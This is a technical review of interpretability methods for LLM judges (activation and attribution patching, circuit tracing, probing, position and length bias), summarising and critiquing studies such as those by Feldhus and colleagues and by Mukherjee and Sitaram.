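For length bias, the clean input could be a concise answer and the corrupted input a padded version. A fraction of 1 means the patch cancelled the padding's whole effect, and 0 means it had no effect. In the toy judge, a concise answer at (2, 0) scores 2.0 and its padded version at (2, 3) scores 3.5. Patching the length coordinate brings the score back to 2.0, a fraction of 1, while patching the quality coordinate leaves it at 3.5, a fraction of 0.

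The fraction becomes unstable when the judge shows little bias on a pair, because the denominator is then close to zero. One way around this is to average the effects over all pairs before dividing, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) does.

For $m$, Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between the logits (the scores before the model converts them to probabilities) of two competing answers, such as "A" and "B" for a pairwise judge. A probability can't fall below zero, so if corruption has already pushed it close to zero, a component that lowers it further can barely change it. In GPT-2, using probability as the metric missed one of two attention heads known to work against the correct answer. For a pointwise judge, the expected rating serves a similar purpose to the logit difference.

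They also compared two ways of corrupting an input: adding random noise to the key words, and replacing them with similar words. In a factual recall task, noise made the most important layers look two to five times as important as replacement did. Noise can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the information under study, so they recommend replacement, and a matched pair is already a form of replacement.

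But length is awkward to patch because padding adds tokens that have no counterpart in the concise answer, so the researcher can't line up the two runs position by position. Feldhus and colleagues avoid this in their study of judge circuits by using pairs with equal token counts, which isn't possible when length is the cue. Researchers can instead patch only the last token of the prompt, which both runs have. But later layers can still get information about length from the unpatched answer tokens, so a small effect from this patch wouldn't show that the information was absent.

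### Patching a single direction

To patch one direction instead of a whole activation, move the corrupted activation along $p$ until its component matches the clean one:

$$h' = h_{\text{corrupted}} + \big(p \cdot h_{\text{clean}} - p \cdot h_{\text{corrupted}}\big)\,p$$

Makelov and colleagues show that this can produce the right change in the output for the wrong reason. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output. The units have values $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so all of the signal passes through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

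Suppose we patch from an input of 3 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 3$. The patch appears to succeed completely, but it used the variation in the first unit to activate the second and left the unit that carries the signal unchanged.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that the model must complete, such as "John gave a bottle of milk to", with the other person's name. Patching one learned direction inside an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer had a small effect in the opposite direction (−8%). When they removed the part of the learned direction that the layer's output weights ignore, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream lost much less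 of its effect in the same test, falling from 140.7% to 127.5%. This is mildly reassuring for work on judges, where most edits are to the residual stream.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their small network the distinction is artificial, because rotating the coordinates makes the "illusory" direction look like the real one. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers reject the dormant-pathway explanation of the GPT-2 result, and propose a comparison with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which doesn't depend on settling the dispute.

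If patching a single direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, the rest of the activation must have the opposite effect. In the toy judge, patching the tilted direction (0.6, 0.8) from the concise answer into the padded one moves the activation from (2, 3) to (0.56, 1.08). The score drops from 3.5 to 1.1, below the concise answer's 2.0, so the recovered fraction is 1.6. The perpendicular direction accounts for −0.6, which brings the total to 1. A researcher who took the larger number as better localisation would again prefer the confounded direction to the true length axis, which recovers exactly 1.

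Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that this addition holds approximately in real networks, for any split into perpendicular parts. They then studied distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired output. In a small Qwen model classifying a film review, patching the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to target the effect of the real input change instead of rewarding ever larger effects.

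### Attribution

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every input, which becomes expensive in a large judge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of the output with respect to each activation. For each component, it multiplies this gradient by the difference between the two activations:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_h m \cdot (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

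Feldhus and colleagues use a version of this for the connections between components. In the toy judge, the estimate is exact because the score is linear. The gradient is (1, 0.5), the difference between the concise and padded answers is (0, −3), and their dot product is −1.5.

Now suppose the judge caps the length bonus at 1 point. The padded answer scores 3.0, and patching its length still lowers the score to 2.0. But at a length of 3 the bonus is at its cap, so a small change in length doesn't affect the score. The gradient is therefore zero, and attribution misses the length coordinate. *AtP* (2024) found a similar problem in real models when attention is saturated, meaning that a small change barely alters where a head attends. It also found that attribution missed some components because their positive and negative effects cancelled.

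Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, beyond the component itself. They give a reliability score that doesn't require any exact patching:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the activations and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output measure. If the score is well below 1, the estimate is probably sound. If it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. They suggest screening every component with attribution, then using the second-derivative term to correct only the doubtful estimates. The correction takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. It wouldn't fix the estimate for the capped toy judge, where the second derivative at the starting point is also zero. A correction in several small steps would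 help there, as would an exact patch.

A few exact patches can correct much of the error in attribution patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components produced 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that errors on one set of prompts predicted errors on another. But attribution should still be checked in each new model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution and patching in one robot-control model (rank correlation 0.097).

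The main evidence from judges concerns direct logit attribution, a different technique with a similar name. It measures how far a component's output would raise "A" over "B" if it went straight to the final unembedding step. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared this measure with the effect of knocking out components in 41 judges and found a correlation of only 0.31. Attribution peaked at layer 30, while the causal effect peaked at layer 18.

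They explain the gap by showing that 82% of the biased effect was indirect. For instance, a head might pass information about length to a later MLP, which then raises "A". Direct attribution assigns this effect to the MLP and none of it to the head. The 0.31 is therefore a good reason to distrust any account of a judge's bias that relies on direct attribution alone, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of gradient attribution, which follows indirect paths.

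### Controls for an edit

Even when an edit changes the verdict, a researcher still has to show that the particular direction or component was responsible.

The usual first control for steering is a random direction of equal size, since any large enough change to a model's activations can disturb its output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies story writing, a random direction reduced the rate of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest steering strengths. The chosen direction had much larger effects, but comparing it only with an unsteered model would have misstated them. One random direction is also a small sample. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses five, so it can report how much the baseline varies.

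Beating a random direction is a fairly easy test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents, so almost any direction taken from real activations should beat it. A direction for a different bias is a harder comparison. If a "flattering label" direction corrects length bias as well as the length direction does, both may just be moving the score. Xu and colleagues include a swap of this kind, partly to rule out that their directions only control the final readout.

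For heads and MLPs, the equivalent control is a random set of components of the same type and number. Feldhus and colleagues compare their ablations with such sets because removing several MLPs from the middle of a network damages it whatever those MLPs do. The control can also expose errors in the analysis, as when Mukherjee and Sitaram first found a correlation of about 0.97 between attribution and causal effect in reward models. A check with random heads showed that this was an artefact, and the corrected correlation was 0.32.

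Finally, the researcher should test the edit on data not used to choose the direction, layer or strength. New questions from the same benchmark may not be enough, because matched pairs from one template can share quirks that a direction will pick up. Xu and colleagues fitted their directions on six benchmarks and held out three others to test whether the same features could predict a judge's failures. When Mukherjee and Sitaram moved a probe from LLMBar to RewardBench 2 without retraining it, its accuracy fell by 0.29.

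## Finding where in the model the verdict is formed

A bias could enter while the model is assessing an answer, or only when it turns the assessment into a letter or a number. If a judge assesses two answers fairly but its last layers make "A" more likely, a developer could avoid the bias by reading the assessment from an earlier layer and ignoring the printed verdict. This won't help if padding an answer makes the assessment itself more favourable.

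Feldhus and colleagues looked for the boundary between the two stages by tracing circuits, while Mukherjee and Sitaram used patching and probing at different depths.

### Tracing the circuit

Feldhus and colleagues studied Gemma-3 at 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 7 and 14 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model rated items from 1 to 5 in five tasks: how grammatical a sentence is (from the dataset CoLA), how well a hypothesis follows from a premise (MNLI), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), how positive a Yelp review is, and how helpful a chatbot's answer is (RewardBench). Only the last task closely resembles what LLM judges usually do.

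For each task, they paired inputs of equal token length and opposite labels, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each edge, or connection between components, affects the expected rating. Their version is "position-aware" because it scores an edge separately at each token position and includes the edges along which attention carries information from one token to another, which a model needs to compare two sentences. The grammar task in Gemma-3-12B had about 1.46 million candidate edges.

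Since attribution only estimates an effect, they checked the result by patching. They ran the corrupted input, restored the top-scoring edges to their clean values, and measured how much of the gap in expected rating this recovered. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of it for the median pair. Gemma-3-27B needed only five edges on RewardBench. Random edges recovered almost nothing. In the four exceptions, recovery stayed near zero for Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench and Yelp, climbed slowly for Llama on MNLI, and peaked at about 40% for Llama on Yelp.

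So a very small set of edges is enough to turn a low rating into a high one, but it isn't the only such set. MNLI was also traced with ACDC, a slower method that tests each edge with its own forward pass. Only 2% to 3% of the edges selected by either method were selected by both. Agreement on components was higher, at 16% in Qwen2.5-7B and 31% in Gemma-3-12B. The comparison used only ten pairs, and several routes through the network may carry the same signal. Still, I would trust the circuit's rough location, in the middle and late layers, more than any list of edges.

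### The shared evaluator and the output branches

For each dataset, Feldhus and colleagues traced a second circuit on the same items, using a prompt that asked for a label such as "Yes" or "No" instead of a rating. They call the overlap of the two circuits the Latent Evaluator, and the parts found in only one circuit Task Formatters. They attribute contradictions between formats to these formatters, or output branches, including Gemma-3-12B's conflicting answers about the boy jumping into a lake.

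The evaluator also seems to be shared across subjects. In Gemma-3-12B, the rating circuits for grammar and entailment shared 61% of their components, and those for grammar and RewardBench shared 49%.

Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, found similar reuse when they patched Llama-3.1-8B as it judged whether documents answered a query. The same components mattered whether the prompt showed one document or two, and a few later heads controlled the form of the output. Both prompts asked for "yes" or "no", so this is evidence that pointwise and pairwise questions share components, but only a weak test of whether different output formats do.

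The attention heads don't follow the order that the names "evaluator" and "formatter" suggest. Of the 17 heads in Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, three were shared, nine belonged only to the rating circuit and five only to the yes-or-no circuit. The shared heads are in the model's last three layers, while the format-specific heads begin at layer 6, so some format-specific processing happens long before the shared heads act.

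### Removing the evaluator

A shared set of components could simply be one that the model needs for everything. To test this, Feldhus and colleagues set the outputs of the evaluator's components to zero and gave the models factual questions. For comparison, they removed random sets with the same number of heads and MLPs. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge:

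| Model | Components removed | Intact | Without evaluator | Without random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In every model but Gemma-3-12B, removing the evaluator did less damage than removing a random set, or no damage at all. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that these four models have a fairly separate module for judging, while Gemma-3-12B's is entangled with other abilities. Removing only Gemma-3-12B's three shared heads lowered its score to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. But removing the same three shared heads made no difference when the model completed factual sentences without options to choose from. These heads may help it compare candidate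 answers, which is itself a kind of judging.

The evidence for a separate module is weaker than the comparison suggests. Qwen2.5-7B still lost 30 points, so its knowledge was hardly spared. The random sets matched the evaluator in size and type but not in depth, and some MLPs matter far more than others. In Qwen2.5-14B, the score after random removal had a standard deviation of 31 points across three trials. A comparison set from the same layers would be fairer. Gemma-3-27B, one of the four "modular" models, also recalled fewer facts without its evaluator (46%) than without a random set (62%).

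The evidence that judgment collapses without the evaluator also comes from a different kind of ablation, which replaced the evaluator's edges one by one with values from the corrupted input. The result supports the claim that these edges carry the judgment, but it isn't directly comparable with results from setting whole components to zero.

### Moving a judgment from one format to another

If the evaluator's output doesn't depend on the format, it should be possible to move it between prompts. Feldhus and colleagues saved the evaluator's activations while a model gave an item a high rating. They then ran the same model on a classification prompt whose natural answer was negative, and overwrote the evaluator's activations with the saved ones. These are the percentages of pairs in which the verdict flipped to the positive label:

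| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Yelp | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| RewardBench | 100 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

*\* 26 pairs or fewer.*

With Qwen2.5-7B, at least 99% of verdicts flipped on three tasks with reasonable sample sizes, and the model always answered with a label, never "5". The activations evidently carried something like "good" but not the rating format. But in 11 of the 24 combinations tested, fewer than 10% of verdicts flipped.

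### Is the output stage at fault?

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the output branches. In their interpretation, the evaluator produces a usable judgment that some branches can't turn into a label. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations may also be specific to a format. Two prompts can use the same components even if those components represent the judgment differently for each prompt.

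One proposed explanation is that entailment has three competing labels, so the transferred signal spreads out and no label dominates. In Gemma-3-27B, the late components spread their output over the three labels far more evenly than they did for similarity. This fits the low entailment scores in four models, but Qwen2.5-7B flipped 99.1% of entailment verdicts with the same three labels. Gemma-3-27B also flipped no grammar verdicts, though that task has only two labels.

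As further evidence, they report that adding a steering direction derived from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average entailment rating from 2.75 to 4.94, and that similar steering worked in the other models. However, both tasks used the 1-to-5 scale, so the result shows that the direction works across subjects but not whether it works across formats.

Feldhus and colleagues also derived the judgment direction from yes-or-no prompts and added it during rating prompts. This steering failed in all five models, even though both prompts concerned sentence similarity. The average rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08 in Qwen2.5-7B and barely moved in Gemma-3-27B (3.71 to 3.70). The largest rise was from 3.04 to 3.47, in Llama. They take this as support for separate output branches, because a judgment direction can't produce a number, which is a branch's job. But the rating branch was still in place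 and could have produced the number, so the steering should have worked if the two prompts represented the judgment in the same way.

Transfers in the reverse direction raise the same difficulty. Feldhus and colleagues moved evaluator activations from positive yes-or-no prompts into rating prompts. The expected rating usually rose a little, but in 22 of 24 combinations fewer than 7% of ratings reached 4 or 5. They again attribute this to competition between labels, here the five ratings. Yet steering with activations from other rating tasks had pushed averages close to 5 despite the same competition. In Qwen2.5-7B, where transfer in the other direction had worked very well, the average grammar rating fell from 2.29 to 1.65.

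Separate evidence suggests that answer formats share at least part of their representation. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) trained probes on yes-or-no prompts and applied them unchanged to prompts answered with "A" or "B". It measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive item above a random negative one. A heavily regularised probe, which stays close to the difference in means, reached 0.83 on yes-or-no prompts and 0.81 on A/B prompts. A lightly regularised probe reached 0.79 on yes-or-no prompts but only 0.69 on A/B prompts, and 0.62 with the letters reversed, presumably because it had learned details of the yes-or-no format along with the judgment.

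A shared direction surrounded by format-specific detail would explain these probe results. It might also explain why overwriting a whole pattern of activations often fails, but not why steering with a difference in means also failed across formats. A format-neutral evaluator is therefore well supported in Qwen2.5-7B, at least from ratings to labels, but unproven in the other four models.

### How deep in the model the verdict forms

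Mukherjee and Sitaram used a less detailed method that they could apply to many more judges. They ran a pairwise judge on an item, ran it again with the two answers swapped, and copied the residual stream at the last token from one run into the other. They repeated this at ten depths and recorded the shallowest depth at which the copying changed the verdict for most pairs.

The median patching depth was 0.58 of the way through the network. The comparison method was a logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding step to an earlier layer to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. The lens first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91, and its depth was greater than the patching depth in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. In a 32-layer model, the two medians are roughly layers 19 and 29.

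The gap probably exists because middle layers hold the relevant information in a form that later layers can use but the unembedding step can't yet decode. A lens would therefore make the verdict seem to form later than it does. The 0.58 figure is approximate, since it comes from ten depths and only 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and it applies to pairwise verdicts. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, the decision formed at 0.9 to 1.0 of the model's depth.

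The patch also changes only the last token, so it shows when enough information has reached that token. The model may have done much of the assessment earlier, at the tokens of the answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) illustrates this with models checking their own answers. Patching the answer's last token restored error detection most at layer 15, while patching the prompt's last token restored it most at layer 35. At two other positions, probes could decode whether the model would detect the error, but patching had no effect at any layer.

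In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) found a similar order of events in Themis and Prometheus, two 32-layer models fine-tuned as judges. They inserted single errors into news summaries, such as a wrong name or a misspelling, and patched activations from the clean versions. Early MLPs registered the error at the altered word. Attention then carried information about it to the last token, mostly at layers 13 to 15 in Themis and over a wider range in Prometheus. Later MLPs turned it into a rating, which could be read with a lens from layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus.

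Most of this structure was already present in Llama-3-8B, the base model for Themis. There the rating could be read with the lens from layer 28, and the MLPs below layer 15 had more influence on the last token. Fine-tuning seems to have sharpened an existing process. The last layer strengthened the effect of the patch on the rating in Themis but counteracted it in Prometheus. Vasava and Jiang used only pairs in which the error changed the rating, so their results describe how these judges process the errors they detect, not why they miss others.

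None of these depths apply directly to a judge that writes out its reasoning first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a judge whose output format put a reasoning field before the verdict. The reasoning text had already committed the judge to a verdict, and the verdict token only copied it. Patching that token would therefore examine the copying step rather than where the verdict was formed.

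### What the printed verdict leaves out

The depth results suggest that information could be present in a judge's middle layers and fail to reach the verdict. In the most striking example, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that verdicts on adversarial LLMBar items agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while a probe agreed 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% without surface features.

The 45.6% is an average over both answer orders. With a single order it was 48.3%, because position bias partly hid the judges' preference for the longer answer. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easy items, so they weren't incapable of the task. In a subset with balanced lengths, the probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%, so length alone can't account for the difference.

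A probe that outperforms the judge's verdict shows that the judge represents the information needed for a better verdict, but not that the judge reached one and failed to report it. Suppose a judge represents whether an answer follows the instruction but gives this little weight in its verdict. A probe trained on human labels, which the judge didn't have, can learn to give it more weight. The probe will then outperform the verdict even though the judge never formed the better judgment.

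Feldhus and colleagues provide a clearer, smaller example of some useful information being lost between the evaluator and the printed rating. For Llama-3.1-8B's similarity ratings, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for the printed rating, 0.77 for the expected rating, and 0.82 for a single direction inside the evaluator, which they found without using human labels. On RewardBench, though, the expected rating did better than the internal direction in four of the five models. A developer can compute the expected rating from the output probabilities, without examining the model's internals.

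### When reading the activations helps

Mukherjee and Sitaram use a surface-confound score to predict when a probe will beat the verdict. The score is the cross-validated accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths to predict which answer people preferred. A score near 0.5 means that length does not help predict the preference, and a score near 1 means that length almost determines it. Computing the score requires some human labels but no access to the judge.

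The table compares the judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders, with the results of a small probe. The probe uses only the lens reading at each layer, so its LLMBar result is lower than the 84.6% from the full activations.

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict | Probe | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 68.4% | 84.0% | +15.6 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 0.80 | 45.6% | 75.8% | +30.2 |
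| RewardBench (easy) | 0.77 | 81.5% | 86.8% | +5.3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 69.7% | 73.9% | +4.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 61.6% | 62.3% | +0.7 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 54.5% | 54.0% | −0.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 60.8% | 62.2% | +1.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 58.2% | 56.3% | −1.9 |

On the last four benchmarks, averaging the verdict over both orders does about as well as the probe. Across all eight, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the probe's gain over a single-order verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest reading the activations when the score is above about 0.75 and advise checking that threshold in new settings.

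A high score can predict a gain for two reasons. Length may be misleading the judge, in which case the probe corrects a real error, or the probe may be learning from the labels that length predicts the answer. On RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier reached 96%, well above the probe. After all nine surface features were removed, a probe scored only 8.6 points higher than one trained on shuffled labels. If shuffled labels give about 50%, as they did on LLMBar, the probe's accuracy was about 59%, below the judges' own 68.4%. Removing the features probably also discarded some real information about quality, since they predicted 98% of the labels. Even so, RewardBench 2 is much weaker evidence than LLMBar that judges encode a better judgment than the one they output.

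Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested two benchmarks in Indian languages on which judges score one answer at a time against a rubric. They predicted that a probe wouldn't help, because length and position can't bias a choice between answers when there is only one. The probes didn't help, but neither the judges' scores nor the probes' tracked the human scores on the 80 human-scored answers per benchmark. The judges' correlations with the human scores were −0.006 and 0.013, and the probes' were 0.017 and −0.053. The result therefore doesn't show that the verdict already contained everything useful.

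### Consequences for debiasing

Some errors seem to arise after a judge has formed a usable assessment. Rounding to a whole-number rating is a clear example, and contradictions between formats in Qwen2.5-7B are a plausible one. A developer can address these errors by changing how they read out the assessment, for instance by using the expected rating, without changing the assessment itself.

The circuits don't show whether length bias or deference to a famous name arises in the same way. Feldhus and colleagues used pairs in which one input was more grammatical, similar or helpful than the other, so the circuits' edges show how a real difference in content affects the rating. Padding might raise the rating through those same edges, in which case cutting them would also damage the judge's ability to recognise good answers. It might instead act through a route that can't be found with these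 pairs.

Tracing the circuit again with pairs that differ only in the cue would help distinguish the two, but this is hard to do for length because the method needs inputs with equal token counts. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for individual biases directly. They traced part of position bias to a small set of attention heads, and length bias to a subspace of the residual stream.

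## Position and length bias

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether current judges still have a position bias, in large part because they count different things. Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and measured a bias of at most 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt.

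### How a net score can hide flips

Soumik's score is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the first answer minus the share on which it chooses the second. The judge may also declare a tie. On 50 pairs, a judge that declared only ties would score 0, and so would one that chose the first answer 25 times and the second 25 times.

Zarei and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and, in their main test, made the judge pick a winner. Let $O_1$ be the share of pairs on which it picks the first slot both times, and $O_2$ the share on which it picks the second slot both times. All of these are flips, because a different summary wins each time. On the remaining pairs the same summary wins once from each slot, which adds nothing to a net score. So

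$$\text{flip rate} = O_1 + O_2, \qquad \text{net score} = O_1 - O_2$$

The table applies these formulas to their results. The prompt placed the article either before or after the two summaries.

| Judge | Article | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% | +0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | −0.18 |
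| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | +0.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | −0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | +0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | −0.01 |

With the article first, GPT-5-mini has a net score of 0.04, the same as Soumik's maximum, but it reverses 27% of its verdicts. With the article last, GPT-OSS-120b looks even more neutral, with a net score of −0.01, but it reverses 24%.

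Judges also flip their verdicts in Soumik's results on MT-Bench, where the two answers differ. One debiasing method in that study judges each pair in both orders and returns a tie if the verdicts disagree. A pair that tied in the original order stays a tie, so any new tie is a pair where the judge preferred one answer in the original order but changed its verdict after the swap. Ties rose from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o, from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 24% to 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik calls this position sensitivity, to distinguish it from a bias towards one slot.

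Cancellation can't explain everything, since DeepSeek's net score of +0.51 is a large bias by Soumik's measure too. The tasks also differ, because identical answers are an obvious tie, whereas Zarei and colleagues forced a choice between similar summaries. Allowing ties doesn't necessarily make verdicts more consistent. When they let judges answer "Equal", DeepSeek did so on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, but the share of pairs on which its two verdicts disagreed rose from 53% to 70%. Disagreement rose in six of the eight settings, partly because judges now named a winner in one order and answered "Equal" in the other.

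### The slot next to the article

Judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight settings, though GPT-OSS-120b did so by only one point when the article came last. DeepSeek strongly favoured the first slot when the article came first and the second slot when the article came last.

The left-to-right design of these models may contribute to position bias, but it can't by itself explain why the favoured slot changes. Because the slot can change, a "prefer the first answer" direction estimated with one prompt layout might shift the judge's preference the wrong way in another.

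Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality. Their evidence fits this idea but hardly tests it. If the idea were true, flips should occur mainly on the most similar pairs, but flipped and stable pairs had almost the same average similarity (0.876 and 0.868, where 1 means identical). They respond that nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases, which leaves little variation to detect.

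### Attention heads that carry position bias

Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for the components behind position bias in 41 judges. They appear to have ranked attention heads by removing them one at a time and measuring the effect, instead of using direct logit attribution, which they had found to be a poor guide. Removing the top-ranked heads together reduced what they call the bias gap by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads.

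Heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the gap by 51% on other benchmarks. Together with the random control, this result is the best evidence so far that particular components of a judge contribute to a known bias.

The edit's effect on individual verdicts is less clear. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't state how many heads they removed or give a formula for the bias gap. If the gap is a net score, it could shrink without any reduction in flips. GPT-5-mini, for example, picked the first slot twice on 8.4% of pairs and the second slot twice on 40.2%. An edit that changed both figures to 24.3% would bring the model's net score to zero but leave its flip rate at 48.6%. Mukherjee and Sitaram also don't report accuracy for judges without these heads, so the edit may make judges less accurate.

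Roughly half of the gap or more survives the removal. Some of the remainder probably runs through MLPs. When Mukherjee and Sitaram split up the indirect part of the biased effect, the share passing through MLPs was 0.63 and the share passing through attention was 0.39. (These come from separate calculations, so they needn't add up to 1.)

They found a set of heads, which falls short of the "localizable circuit" they describe because a circuit also includes the connections between components. They did not establish which tokens those heads attend to, what the heads write into the residual stream, or which later components use that output. The removal experiment could succeed whether a head responds to the label "A" or to whichever answer is nearest the question. Repeating it with the question moved, as Zarei and colleagues moved the article, would help distinguish these two cases.

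Reward models read one answer at a time, so they can't favour an answer for its slot, but they can be biased by where the correct option appears in a multiple-choice question. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option around the list and measured how much accuracy varied. On maths questions, the standard deviation across four positions was most extreme, at 27.7 percentage points, for an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. It dropped to 4.3 when they projected out directions for the four positions. The edit had mixed results in other models, and in Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer ones, it made almost no difference (7.6 before and 7.7 after).

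### Predicting a flip from one order

Checking whether a judge's verdict flips when the answers are swapped normally takes two judgments. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tried to predict the flip from the first judgment alone. Their judges wrote brief reasoning and a confidence rating, then a verdict. They trained a linear probe on the residual stream just before the verdict token to estimate the probability of a flip, using the swapped run only for training labels.

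The table compares the probe with a baseline that used the judge's stated confidence, the logits for the two verdicts, the answers' lengths and the judge's choice. It gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) on 534 pairs from JudgeBench. The last column gives the result when the probe was trained on JudgeBench and applied unchanged to 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Flip rate | Baseline | Probe | Probe on MT-Bench |
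|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The activations clearly contain information about flips that these outward signs miss. The transfer to MT-Bench suggests that it isn't specific to JudgeBench's questions.

These results don't show that the probe found a cause of position bias. When two answers are almost equally good, answer order can more easily change the verdict, and the judge's activations may encode that the comparison is close. A probe could then predict flips by detecting closeness, even if the signal it reads plays no part in the order effect. For Qwen3-8B, the baseline, which includes the judge's confidence and the logit gap, already reached 0.776, so something like closeness probably accounts for much of the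 prediction. It can't fully explain the prediction for Llama, whose baseline was at chance.

The label also counts a reversal as a flip whichever slot won both times. A direction that predicts flips may therefore not indicate which slot is favored, so a developer who wanted to correct the verdict wouldn't know which way to adjust it. Shaik and colleagues did not run the obvious causal test, which is to remove the probe's direction and see whether flips become rarer. They claim only that the activations are predictive.

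Predicting flips may still be useful. On JudgeBench, the first-order verdict matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of stable pairs but only 47% to 51% of pairs that flipped. A developer could run the second order only when the probe gives a high risk of a flip, although Shaik and colleagues did not measure how much computation this would save.

### When a preference for length is a mistake

If a judge's verdict changes when the same answers are presented in a different order, it must be wrong in at least one order. A preference for the longer answer is not necessarily an error, because the longer answer may be better.

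Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the two possibilities. They start from the win rate, the share of questions on which a judge rates a model's answer above a reference answer. They then assume that the quality $Q$ a judge sees in answer $z$ to question $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

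$D$ is desirability, which doesn't depend on length and covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Conditional entropy measures it as roughly how unpredictable the answer's text is given the question.

Hu and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4 both to write answers and to judge them. When they repeated an answer three times in a row, tripling its length but not its information mass, it lost to the original more often than it won. Concise answers and answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Longer answers won when they asked GPT-4 for more detail without lowering desirability. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through the information it brings.

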